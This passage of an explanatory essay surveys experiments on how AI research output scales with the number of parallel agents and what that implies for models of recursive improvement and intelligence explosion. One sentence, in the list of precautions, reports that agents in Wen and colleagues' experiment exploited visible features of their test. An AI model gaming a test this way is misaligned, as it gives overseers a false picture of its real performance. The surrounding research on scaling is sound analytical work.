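In August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a model with it and tested the result. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the problem. On deception the average was 85%, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The difference in scores may therefore be due more to repeated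 attempts than to the quality of the ideas.

The methods transferred better this time and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. However, Anthropic did not compare different numbers of agents, and the ideas were not very varied. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique.

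### Splitting one budget among several agents

Adding agents usually adds computing as well, so Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave small groups, typically of three or four agents, the same total computing budget as a single agent. They tested four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents never communicated, and a final step combined their answers. In centralized groups, a coordinating agent handed out work and checked it. In decentralized groups, the agents debated among themselves. Hybrid groups had a coordinator and some direct contact between the other agents. The tasks were fixed exercises rather than research.

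| Task | Change from one agent, best kind of group | Change from one agent, worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In the planning task, each step changes the materials available for the next, so a second agent has little to do until the first has finished. Across all tasks and groups, the average change was −3.5%.

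These budgets were tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or about 1,200 for each member of a group of four. A single agent took about 7 rounds of reasoning per task and a hybrid group about 44, so each round had to be very short. The experiment is good evidence against splitting a small budget, but it provides little evidence about adding agents with their own budgets.

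Kim and colleagues published the revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They had now tested 260 combinations of model, task and group, and found that the most reliable predictor of how much a group helped was how well one agent did alone. Extra agents were unlikely to help once a single agent's success rate passed a threshold, which the first version put at about 45%. This rule correctly predicted the effect of collaboration in 94% of the cases they checked on two further sets of tasks.

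Stronger models therefore gain less from collaboration on any given task, because one agent working alone leaves less for others to add. Collaboration could still help as models improve, since laboratories move on to problems that a single agent mostly fails to solve.

### What agents gain from sharing discoveries

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on hard problems and gave each agent a full budget. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions. A single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded in less than 1% of its attempts. Teams that shared a log of findings succeeded 4.6% of the time with three agents and 8.0% with five. It took 13 agents working separately to match the teams of three, and 33 to match the teams of five.

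When teams grew from three agents to five, the success rate rose slightly more than in proportion to team size. But teams of five used about 24 million tokens, compared with about 8 million for teams of three, so the success rate grew only with roughly the square root of tokens used (an exponent of about 0.5). The result also depends on very few games, because teams of five finished only four of the 25 games at least once.

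Park and colleagues varied the number of actions allowed in two of these games. Five agents sharing the actions normally allowed to one did worse than a single agent, as Kim and colleagues' results would suggest. Five agents with a full allowance each did far better than a single agent with five times the usual number of actions. On one game, the team finished 65% of its attempts, while the single agent's success rate never exceeded 10%.

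In another task, four agents that shared their results had 96 hours to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. One found a design that reuses the same small set of parameters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. The agents then improved different parts of it. Much later, an agent whose version had fallen behind combined it with another agent's and retook the lead. The team's final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best earlier human solution.

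This looks a lot like the recombination that Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, although all four agents were copies of one model. The team trailed the separate agents for about the first hour before the benefit appeared. The benefit also depended on a reliable score. On a set of tasks where agents couldn't easily tell which partial solution was better, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones.

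### From one agent to a hundred

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of numbers of agents so far in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used up to 100 copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 open-ended tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and completing formal proofs. Each agent usually worked for 12 hours, so total computing grew with the number of agents. Only the best result counted, whether the agents worked separately, in teams of ten that each had a forum, or (on four tasks) in one large team.

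| Task and unit | One agent | Best of 100 separate agents | One team of ten | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying items in a network (points out of 100) | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Completing formal proofs (% completed) | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Speeding up one chip program (runs per millisecond) | 7.3 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Speeding up another (words or word parts per millisecond) | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

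Adding more separate agents soon brought diminishing returns. Twenty achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. The best of N draws from a normal distribution levels off in a similar way as N grows. Teams of ten have a higher average result because members build on one another's work, and running ten teams still leaves ten results to choose from. With 100 agents in total, ten teams of ten beat separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average across all 12.

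In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one team of 100 agents did worse than one team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried both, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. They attribute this to copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Yang and colleagues also found that agents' outputs became more alike as their number grew. But Wang and colleagues did only one or two runs per task with 100 agents. Some of the decline may also come from the design of the agents' forum, because its index listed only the newest and the unread posts in the largest teams. The researchers did not try teams that pool their results halfway through, as Derex and Boyd's players did successfully.

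The proof task comes closest to a count of research output, because its score is the share of missing proofs the agents supply. The best of ten teams supplied about 16 times as many proofs as one agent, an exponent of about 0.6. For 100 separate agents, the exponent was only about 0.37. Both exponents would presumably have been higher if the agents had merged the proofs from every team or agent instead of keeping only the best set.

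That advantage didn't hold when the researchers repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Separate agents did slightly better than teams on the proofs, and teams were ahead at every budget on only three of the eight tasks. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that groups add less when one agent already does well, and it means an exponent measured with one model may not apply to the next.

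### How much time more agents save

A company might pay for more agents to get the same result sooner. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this by dividing the work among 1 to 15 agents while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. One task was to make a program run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated chip.

| Agents | Hours to spend one billion tokens | Clock cycles at the end (fewer is better) |
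|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,109 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,112 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,113 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,107 |

Fifteen agents reached practically the same final result as one agent in less than a sixth of the time, which gives a λ of about 0.7. However, most of the time saving came from the first seven agents. Going from 7 to 15 cut the time by only 19%, which implies a λ of about 0.3 over that range.

On four larger programming tasks, 15 agents finished 7.3 times sooner on average, but fewer agents always achieved the best final score. These comparisons are noisy because most arrangements were run only once. On one task, the score was 15 points with one agent, 45 with three, 18 with seven and 38 with 15. These differences seem more likely to reflect chance than the number of agents.

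Physical experiments gave lower returns. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own robot and timed how long groups took to teach the robots a skill. Going from one agent to eight cut the teaching time from about five hours to two for pushing a T-shaped block into place, and from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes for inserting pins into holes. Both speedups imply a λ of about 0.4, close to the chess estimate.

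A shortage of robots can't explain this, because every new agent came with one. But agents in larger groups spent more time summarizing one another's work, and their robots stood idle more of the day. As groups grew, the number of tokens needed for a successful method also rose much faster than the time needed fell.

SkyPilot, a company that sells tools for this kind of work, reported that automated research went about nine times as fast on 16 processors as on one, which implies an exponent of about 0.8. But SkyPilot simulated the one-processor baseline instead of running it, and it compared numbers of processors, not numbers of researchers.

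### Why a single agent is a poor baseline

Single agents often get stuck, which can make groups look better than they are. On Wang and colleagues' network task, working for another six hours raised an agent's average score from 52.0 to 52.7. The better of two separate six-hour agents scored 57.6 for the same total working time. Under the Jones law, doubling the time should help at least as much as doubling the workers unless λ is above 1. A more likely explanation than a λ above 1 is that the first agent had stopped making progress and a new agent had not.

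Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents make smaller and smaller changes as their history grows. When agents stalled on a programming contest, they either let them continue or restarted them with only their best solution. A single agent gained 1.6% by continuing and 4.5% by restarting. A team of four gained 1.4% by continuing and 9.2% by restarting. For both, restarting cost little more than half as much as continuing.

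Part of the apparent benefit of using more agents therefore comes from fresh starts, which a single agent could also have. In one of Tan and colleagues' tasks, improving the training of a small language model, four separate agents did no better on average than one agent at the same total cost. Four communicating agents with regular fresh starts did about 2% better.

How agents divide the work also affects the comparison. Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of nine others, and on the network task and two others these teams did even worse than separate agents. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's findings only through it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, by contrast, a coordinating agent helped. It received a fresh summary of all the experiments in each round and gave each worker a different experiment to try. Removing these assignments reduced progress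 by 10% to 84%, although the coordinator used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

Specialized roles also seem to help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had different roles produced chip programs with 1.3% to 33.9% less delay than those from agents that only shared results. An estimate of λ therefore depends on how the agents are organized as well as on the agents themselves. Trammell calls such methods of organizing agents "parallelization technology."

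### A problem that people have already worked on

Most of these tasks left plenty of easy improvements to find, but the NanoGPT speedrun has fewer. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight processors, and people have been improving the record since 2024.

In April 2026 METR classified all 77 records up to that March, which together had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. An AI agent shared credit with a person for four of the records. All four used or adapted known techniques, and none was a deep new idea, whereas people had invented methods that later went into much larger models. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which everyone else had missed. METR points out that many recent human records were no deeper, so four examples can't show that agents are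 less inventive.

Prime Intellect, which provides computing for AI, later gave agents far more attempts at the speedrun, with about 10,000 runs in its first report. These agents also mostly tuned and recombined known methods.

In July METR estimated that people need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, then ran six expensive attempts with agents for comparison. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but they matched what people would have achieved for the same money only up to a budget of about $3,000 at most. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, so cheaper agents alone would not have lowered the totals much.

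METR compares this to picking apples. Agents that can reach only the lower branches pick those apples cheaply, but doubling the spending doesn't double the harvest. METR varied spending, not the number of agents, but the same reasoning applies to both. A thousand copies of a model would pick the lower apples sooner but reach no higher. A better model, or one with different habits, could reach higher branches.

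### How to measure λ

The experiments differ in what they varied and what they held constant.

| Experiment | Agents compared | Same total computing? | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Nine only | Number not varied | Open research problem with a score |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | None | Number not varied | Open research problems with scores |
| Kim and colleagues | One and small groups | Yes | Fixed tasks |
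| Park and colleagues | One to five | Only in some tests | Games and open-ended engineering |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 100 | Only between arrangements of the same number | Open-ended engineering and proofs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 to 15 | Yes, in tokens | Open-ended engineering |
| Xiao and colleagues | One, four and eight | No | Fixed goal, free choice of method |
| Tan and colleagues | One and four | Yes, in cost | Open-ended engineering and small-scale AI training |
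| METR, July 2026 | None | Number not varied | Small-scale AI training |

Larger deployments are less informative about λ. In 2026 Anthropic had roughly 950 Claude agents search DNA databases, but there was no smaller group for comparison. Such a search also divides easily, because each agent can take its own share of the data.

The Jones law suggests a better experiment. Suppose groups of different sizes start from the same method and work until they reach the same level of efficiency. If effort stays constant during each run, the time T that a group needs is

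T = constant / E^λ

The constant depends on the starting point, the target and the difficulty exponent β, but not on the size of the group. It therefore cancels when we compare two groups:

λ = ln(T₁ / T₂) / ln(E₂ / E₁)

If 10 agents need 40 hours to reach the same score that 100 agents reach in 16, λ is about 0.4. Most existing studies instead report the score after a fixed time or budget. These scores depend on both λ and β, because the larger group spends more of its time on the harder improvements near the end.

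Testing a third group size would show whether the curve is a power law. Under a power law with λ = 0.4, 1,000 agents would need about 6.4 hours. If returns were logarithmic and fit the first two sizes, they would need 10 hours.

Repeating the runs matters more than testing many group sizes. If times vary by about 30% from run to run, three runs each with 10 and 100 agents would give λ with a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.8, the two values that gave very different forecasts for the first year after a jump in effort. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, three runs at each of the three sizes would cost about $550,000 if λ is 0.4. Experiments on larger models would cost far more.

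*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends fixing the budgets in advance and using the same tasks, models, tools and rules for stopping at every budget. Where people judge the results, they should not know which budget produced them. The experiments with agents suggest some further precautions:

- Every group should be able to start afresh when it stalls, including a group of one.
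- Pilot runs should find a good arrangement for each size, since 100 agents in one team and in ten teams perform so differently.
- The final test should use data and models that the agents have never had access to, because the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment exploited features of the test they could see.

The experiment also needs two versions. In one, computing for experiments grows with the number of agents, to estimate the return to expanding a whole laboratory. In the other, it stays fixed, to estimate the return to adding researchers to an existing laboratory. The first version requires a lot of hardware. For one team of 100 agents on a chip task, Wang and colleagues needed 140 advanced processors at once, 100 of them to test the agents' programs.

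No experiment has measured this curve beyond 100 agents, while the forecasts concern thousands or millions. The longest runs lasted about five days, too short to show whether discoveries keep opening up new lines of work. Most of the agents got their scores within hours, whereas a new training method may need weeks of testing on a large model. Extra agents can't shorten a test that has to run from start to finish. People chose the problem and the measure of success in every experiment, so the effect of the number of agents on the search for good problems is still unmeasured.

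## What this means for models of recursive improvement

Most models of recursive improvement use the Jones law with one change. In these models, research effort grows because research makes AI researchers cheaper to run, whereas in the human economy it grows because companies and universities hire more people.

### Closing the loop

Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort E is then proportional to efficiency A, and the Jones law becomes

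growth rate of A = θ A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency adds researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The table shows three cases with λ = 0.6, in which the first doubling takes six months.

| Time taken (months) | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
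|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 6 | 20.9 |
| All ten doublings | 35 | 60 | 121 |

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Intervals that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 46 months. No real program can be infinitely efficient, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the process first.

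With r = 0.75, progress slows down, but automation still helps a lot. If the number of researchers had stayed constant rather than growing with efficiency, the same ten doublings would have taken about 172 years instead of ten.

Central estimates of r for different areas of software fall on both sides of 1. Even a precise estimate of r wouldn't settle the timing, because how sharply growth accelerates also depends on λ. Shulman's figures for computer chips imply an r of about 4.8. In his example, which assumes that λ = 1, the first doubling takes twelve months and the second about seven. If each doubling time kept shrinking by the same ratio, the series would reach infinity after about 28 months. With the same r but λ = 0.4, the second doubling would take 9.6 months and the series would reach infinity after about 61 months.

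### Logarithmic returns

The outcome changes completely if returns to more researchers are logarithmic. With ln E in place of E^λ, the law becomes

growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) ln E

Going from 1,000 AI researchers to 2,000 now raises the growth rate by only 10%, and going from a million to two million raises it by 5%. As with human researchers, growth therefore fades towards zero in the end if β is above zero. The turning point comes when ln E reaches 1/β. For a laboratory that starts with 1,000 AI researchers, it could come immediately or extremely late:

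| β | AI researchers when growth peaks | Peak growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Growth falls from the start | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1.06 times |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 1.5 times |
| 0.023 | 8 billion billion | 2.7 times |

The last row uses the value that fits Moore's law if returns are logarithmic. A power law with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.08 fits the same history equally well, but once AI researchers' output feeds back into their own research, it gives growth that accelerates without limit. With logarithmic returns, growth never exceeds 2.7 times its starting rate. The fit to Moore's law therefore can't determine whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

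If β is zero, growth keeps accelerating under logarithmic returns. The growth rate doubles each time the number of researchers is squared. Starting from 1,000 researchers, with efficiency initially doubling every six months, the laboratory would have a million researchers after about 3.5 years, a trillion after seven and a trillion trillion after ten. This is faster than any exponential growth, but efficiency never becomes infinite in a finite time.

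Henrich's model, the best-known model of the population-size effect, takes this logarithmic form apart from the copying loss. β is 0 if a skill score is the logarithm of efficiency and 1 if it is efficiency itself. In both cases, the model doesn't produce the runaway growth that a power law with r above 1 does.

### A limit on how many researchers can work at once

Under both the power law and the logarithm, enough extra researchers could speed up progress to any pace. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In the paper's example of a factory that makes robots, no number of today's engineers could double productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

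AI research has similar serial steps, which have to wait for earlier ones to finish. In a training run, some computations need the results of previous ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but each experiment gets shorter only if the technology improves, for example through faster chips.

A standard calculation in computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, and ten of those days involve work that nobody can divide. Ten researchers finish in 19 days, 100 researchers in 10.9 days and a million in just over ten. In general, if a share s of the work is indivisible, N researchers finish faster by a factor of

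speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

When s is a tenth, no number of researchers can speed up the project more than tenfold.

Such a limit can be easy to miss in small experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' chip task, 15 agents finished about 6.6 times as fast as one. A power law with λ = 0.7 fits that result, but so does a model in which 9% of the work can't be divided among agents. For 1,000 agents, the power law predicts a speed-up of about 125 times, while the second model predicts only about 11 times.

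Coordination also limits how many researchers are useful at once. According to Trammell, a million AI researchers would need to make plans that don't duplicate one another, learn from one another's results, and combine their work. Parallelization technology, such as Anthropic's agent teams, helps them do this. Another example would be a simulator that let the robot factory test many changes at once. The limit need not be permanent, because better parallelization technology raises it.

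In Trammell's model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the technology for using them together. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of research inputs was the more important constraint. Once AI automates research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than before. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

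- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the conventional model still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

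A simplified version shows how sensitive the outcome is. It assumes that λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and the laboratory has already reached the limit on useful researchers. Each doubling of efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many researchers, but may raise the limit by a smaller factor.

| Rise in the limit when efficiency doubles | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% less |
| 75% | 6% less |
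| 59% | The same |
| 40% | 8% more |

If the limit rises by 75% with each doubling, then after ten doublings the laboratory could run 1,024 times as many researchers but could use only about 269 times as many. Growth would still accelerate, but more slowly. If the limit rises by less than 59% with each doubling, growth slows even though r is 1.5.

Replacing people with AI might raise the limit a great deal in one step. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same context, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But which of the three cases applies depends on how quickly the limit keeps rising afterwards, not on this one jump.

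There is little evidence on how fast better coordination raises the number of agents that can usefully work on a problem. Wang and colleagues found that 100 agents did better in ten teams of ten than in one large team, so reorganization can make more agents useful, but a single comparison can't show how long such gains continue. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents, finding the size at which extra agents stop helping, and tracking how that size changes as developers invest in better coordination.

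It is hard to dispute that some limit exists, since an indivisible test takes time however many agents are waiting for it. How high the limit is remains much less certain. A limit of a billion researchers would make little difference to the first year of automated research, whereas a limit of a thousand would make most of a very large workforce useless. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasting one from the past growth of research inputs and efficiency alone.

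### A forecast based on the power law

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research at one company. They define this as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed, and its software improves until it approaches a limit on how efficient AI can be.

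Their version of the Jones law treats research as a combination of labour and computing for experiments, so it has an extra exponent, α, for the contribution of labour. If the number of researchers doubles while computing stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^p, where p = λα. Progress now accelerates when r = λα/β is above 1.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
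| Speed-up from twice as many researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |
| Speed-up from 1,000 times as many | 2.8 times | 7.9 times | 63 times |

The median combines λ = 0.6 with α = 0.5. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about λ, and the value of α is based on the assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress. With α = 0.5, their range for p corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 1.2. This range covers most estimates from human research and from experiments with agents, but it doesn't allow for logarithmic returns or a limit like Trammell's.

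Their estimate of r starts at 1.4, a figure from computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because computing for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can't exploit new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

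Each step is reasonable, but the estimate of r is close enough to 1 that changing a single judgement can reverse the conclusion. Without the allowance for improvements after training, the same steps would give an r of about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

The simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, will happen within one year. The chance of ten years of progress within one year is about 20%. Within four months, the chance is about 40% for three years of progress and about 10% for ten years.

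In Davidson and Houlden's model, getting three years of AI progress in one year depends little on the feedback loop. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up that lasted a year would be enough, and their median assumption is that software progress becomes eight times as fast as soon as AI takes over the research. With every parameter at its median, the pace rises by only about another 16% over the first three months, then declines as software approaches its limit. The year ends with a little over three years of overall progress.

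The assumption about the initial jump therefore matters more than the one about r, at least near the medians. It rests on several rough methods, including a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of how much faster AI progress would become ranged from 2 to 20 times. Another method applied the model's own equation with the median values of λ and α. But the simulations draw the initial jump and the return to parallel labour separately, so a simulation with very poor returns to extra researchers can still begin with a 32-fold jump.

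Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their forecast, and they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They are especially unsure how far software can improve. Their estimates range from a million-fold to ten-million-billion-fold and depend on rough comparisons with how efficiently people learn.

Even the historical rate of software progress is uncertain. In a review of estimates of that rate, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change them by nearly a factor of ten. It also reports that much of the measured improvement might come from a few techniques that help more as training runs get larger. If so, AI researchers working on fixed hardware would make less progress than a simple extrapolation of past trends suggests. Davidson and Houlden allow for this when they lower r from 3 to 1.7, but they base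 the size of the correction on a comparison of two estimates for image recognition.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The fixed α in that forecast bears on premise 5, that no other input runs short, because it assumes that a laboratory can always make up for a shortage of computing by adding researchers, although at a diminishing rate. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing fairly easily. If it is below 1, each input depends on the other, and a shortage of computing eventually limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

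*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what σ means for recursive improvement. The table applies the paper's conditions to a laboratory where labour and computing are equally important at first, and shows how research effort changes if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing stays the same.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Condition for accelerating growth |
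|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | λ is above β |
| 1 | 32 times | λ/2 is above β |
| 0.5 | 2 times | β is below 0 |
| 0 | None | β is below 0 |

With σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort. Growth could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning progress gets easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then eventually have produced an explosion without AI.

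The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, firms should have responded by buying far more computing per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

Testing an idea for the largest models may require an experiment nearly as large as those models, and the models were growing quickly. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing by how many such experiments a firm could run, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

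The estimates conflict because one uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell, while the other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because each experiment needed so many more units. Firms meanwhile spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. With a falling price, this suggests that computing can replace other inputs, but with a rising price, it suggests that firms can't do without computing.

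Both estimates use only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on computing for research, so they assumed it was always a third as large as computing for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that, for the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

A fixed ratio is doubtful. Denain and Wu, using newer evidence from the stock market listings of the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai, describe how firms also use computing to test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models they never release. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way. The lower figure is just below the level at which labour can easily replace computing.

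The return to adding AI researchers depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models. A laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-scale test if experiments a thousandth of the size are usually good enough. But if new methods often fail at full scale, a million AI researchers will wait for the same few large tests. METR's attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that compute matters even at small scale, since experiments accounted for most of the cost. An AI that could predict large-scale results from small experiments better than people can would get more out of the same chips, but that gain would come from the researchers' ability rather than their number.

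### Faster and more able researchers

Estimates based only on the number of AI researchers could greatly understate the speed of progress. These systems may think much faster than people, and they may become better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill known as research taste.

Speeding up researchers has a different effect from adding more of them. A researcher who works twice as fast gets through serial steps in half the time and doesn't need to coordinate with a second person. In Davidson and Houlden's model, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Faster thinking avoids the loss from working in parallel, but the gain is still far less than 30-fold because the experiments take as long as before.

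Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. Copies could become more intelligent much faster than people can. They presumably won't leave to start competing companies, as human researchers do. Developers might also eventually make them more varied than any human team, although they are much less varied now. To illustrate why variety matters, Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

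He replies that a larger number of researchers is still the main way in which AI speeds up research in most models of recursive improvement. For example, Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in the effective computing behind an AI system might allow 1,000 times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponents, the extra copies would make progress about eight times as fast, and the extra speed would double it. The extra copies contribute more than the extra speed despite strongly diminishing returns, but the example doesn't include a figure for the gain from greater ability.

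Modellers often convert ability into an equivalent number of copies. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This works only if some number of copies would have the same effect as the improvement. In the project with ten indivisible days, a researcher who does everything 20 times as fast finishes in a twentieth of the time. Ordinary researchers can't match this, however many there are, because together they can speed up the project at most tenfold.

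The objection is therefore right about forecasts, since AI research could keep accelerating after additional copies stopped helping. But it doesn't support the argument from human populations, because if speed and ability produce most of the acceleration, the AI researchers' progress has little to do with the size of their collective brain.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of how much AI already contributes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

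Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models. All these figures describe well-specified tasks, and progress may have been different on work that is harder to score.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

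*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz describes METR as observing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. The public therefore can't tell whether METR measured the return to running more agents or simply saw no sign that overall progress was slowing.

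Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% estimate. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that after accounting for this added compute, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments is a separate input.

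Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If both inputs rise 2.5-fold, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If only labour rises 2.5-fold, progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with the full 2.5-fold increase is reasonable if its help was the reason for buying the extra computing. But a model of recursive improvement on fixed hardware should count only the smaller increase, since the laboratory in that model can't buy more chips.

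Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project. She reasons in three steps:

1. Algorithms are only one source of AI progress, so algorithmic progress must have become about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. If labour and experimental computing are equally important, labour must have become about four to nine times as productive to achieve this without extra computing.
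3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour productivity must by now be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The amount of code they write also provides indirect evidence. Anthropic reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is of similar quality. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. If half of the original work is something other than coding and every result needs both, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the output, as a commenter on Kwa's note points out.

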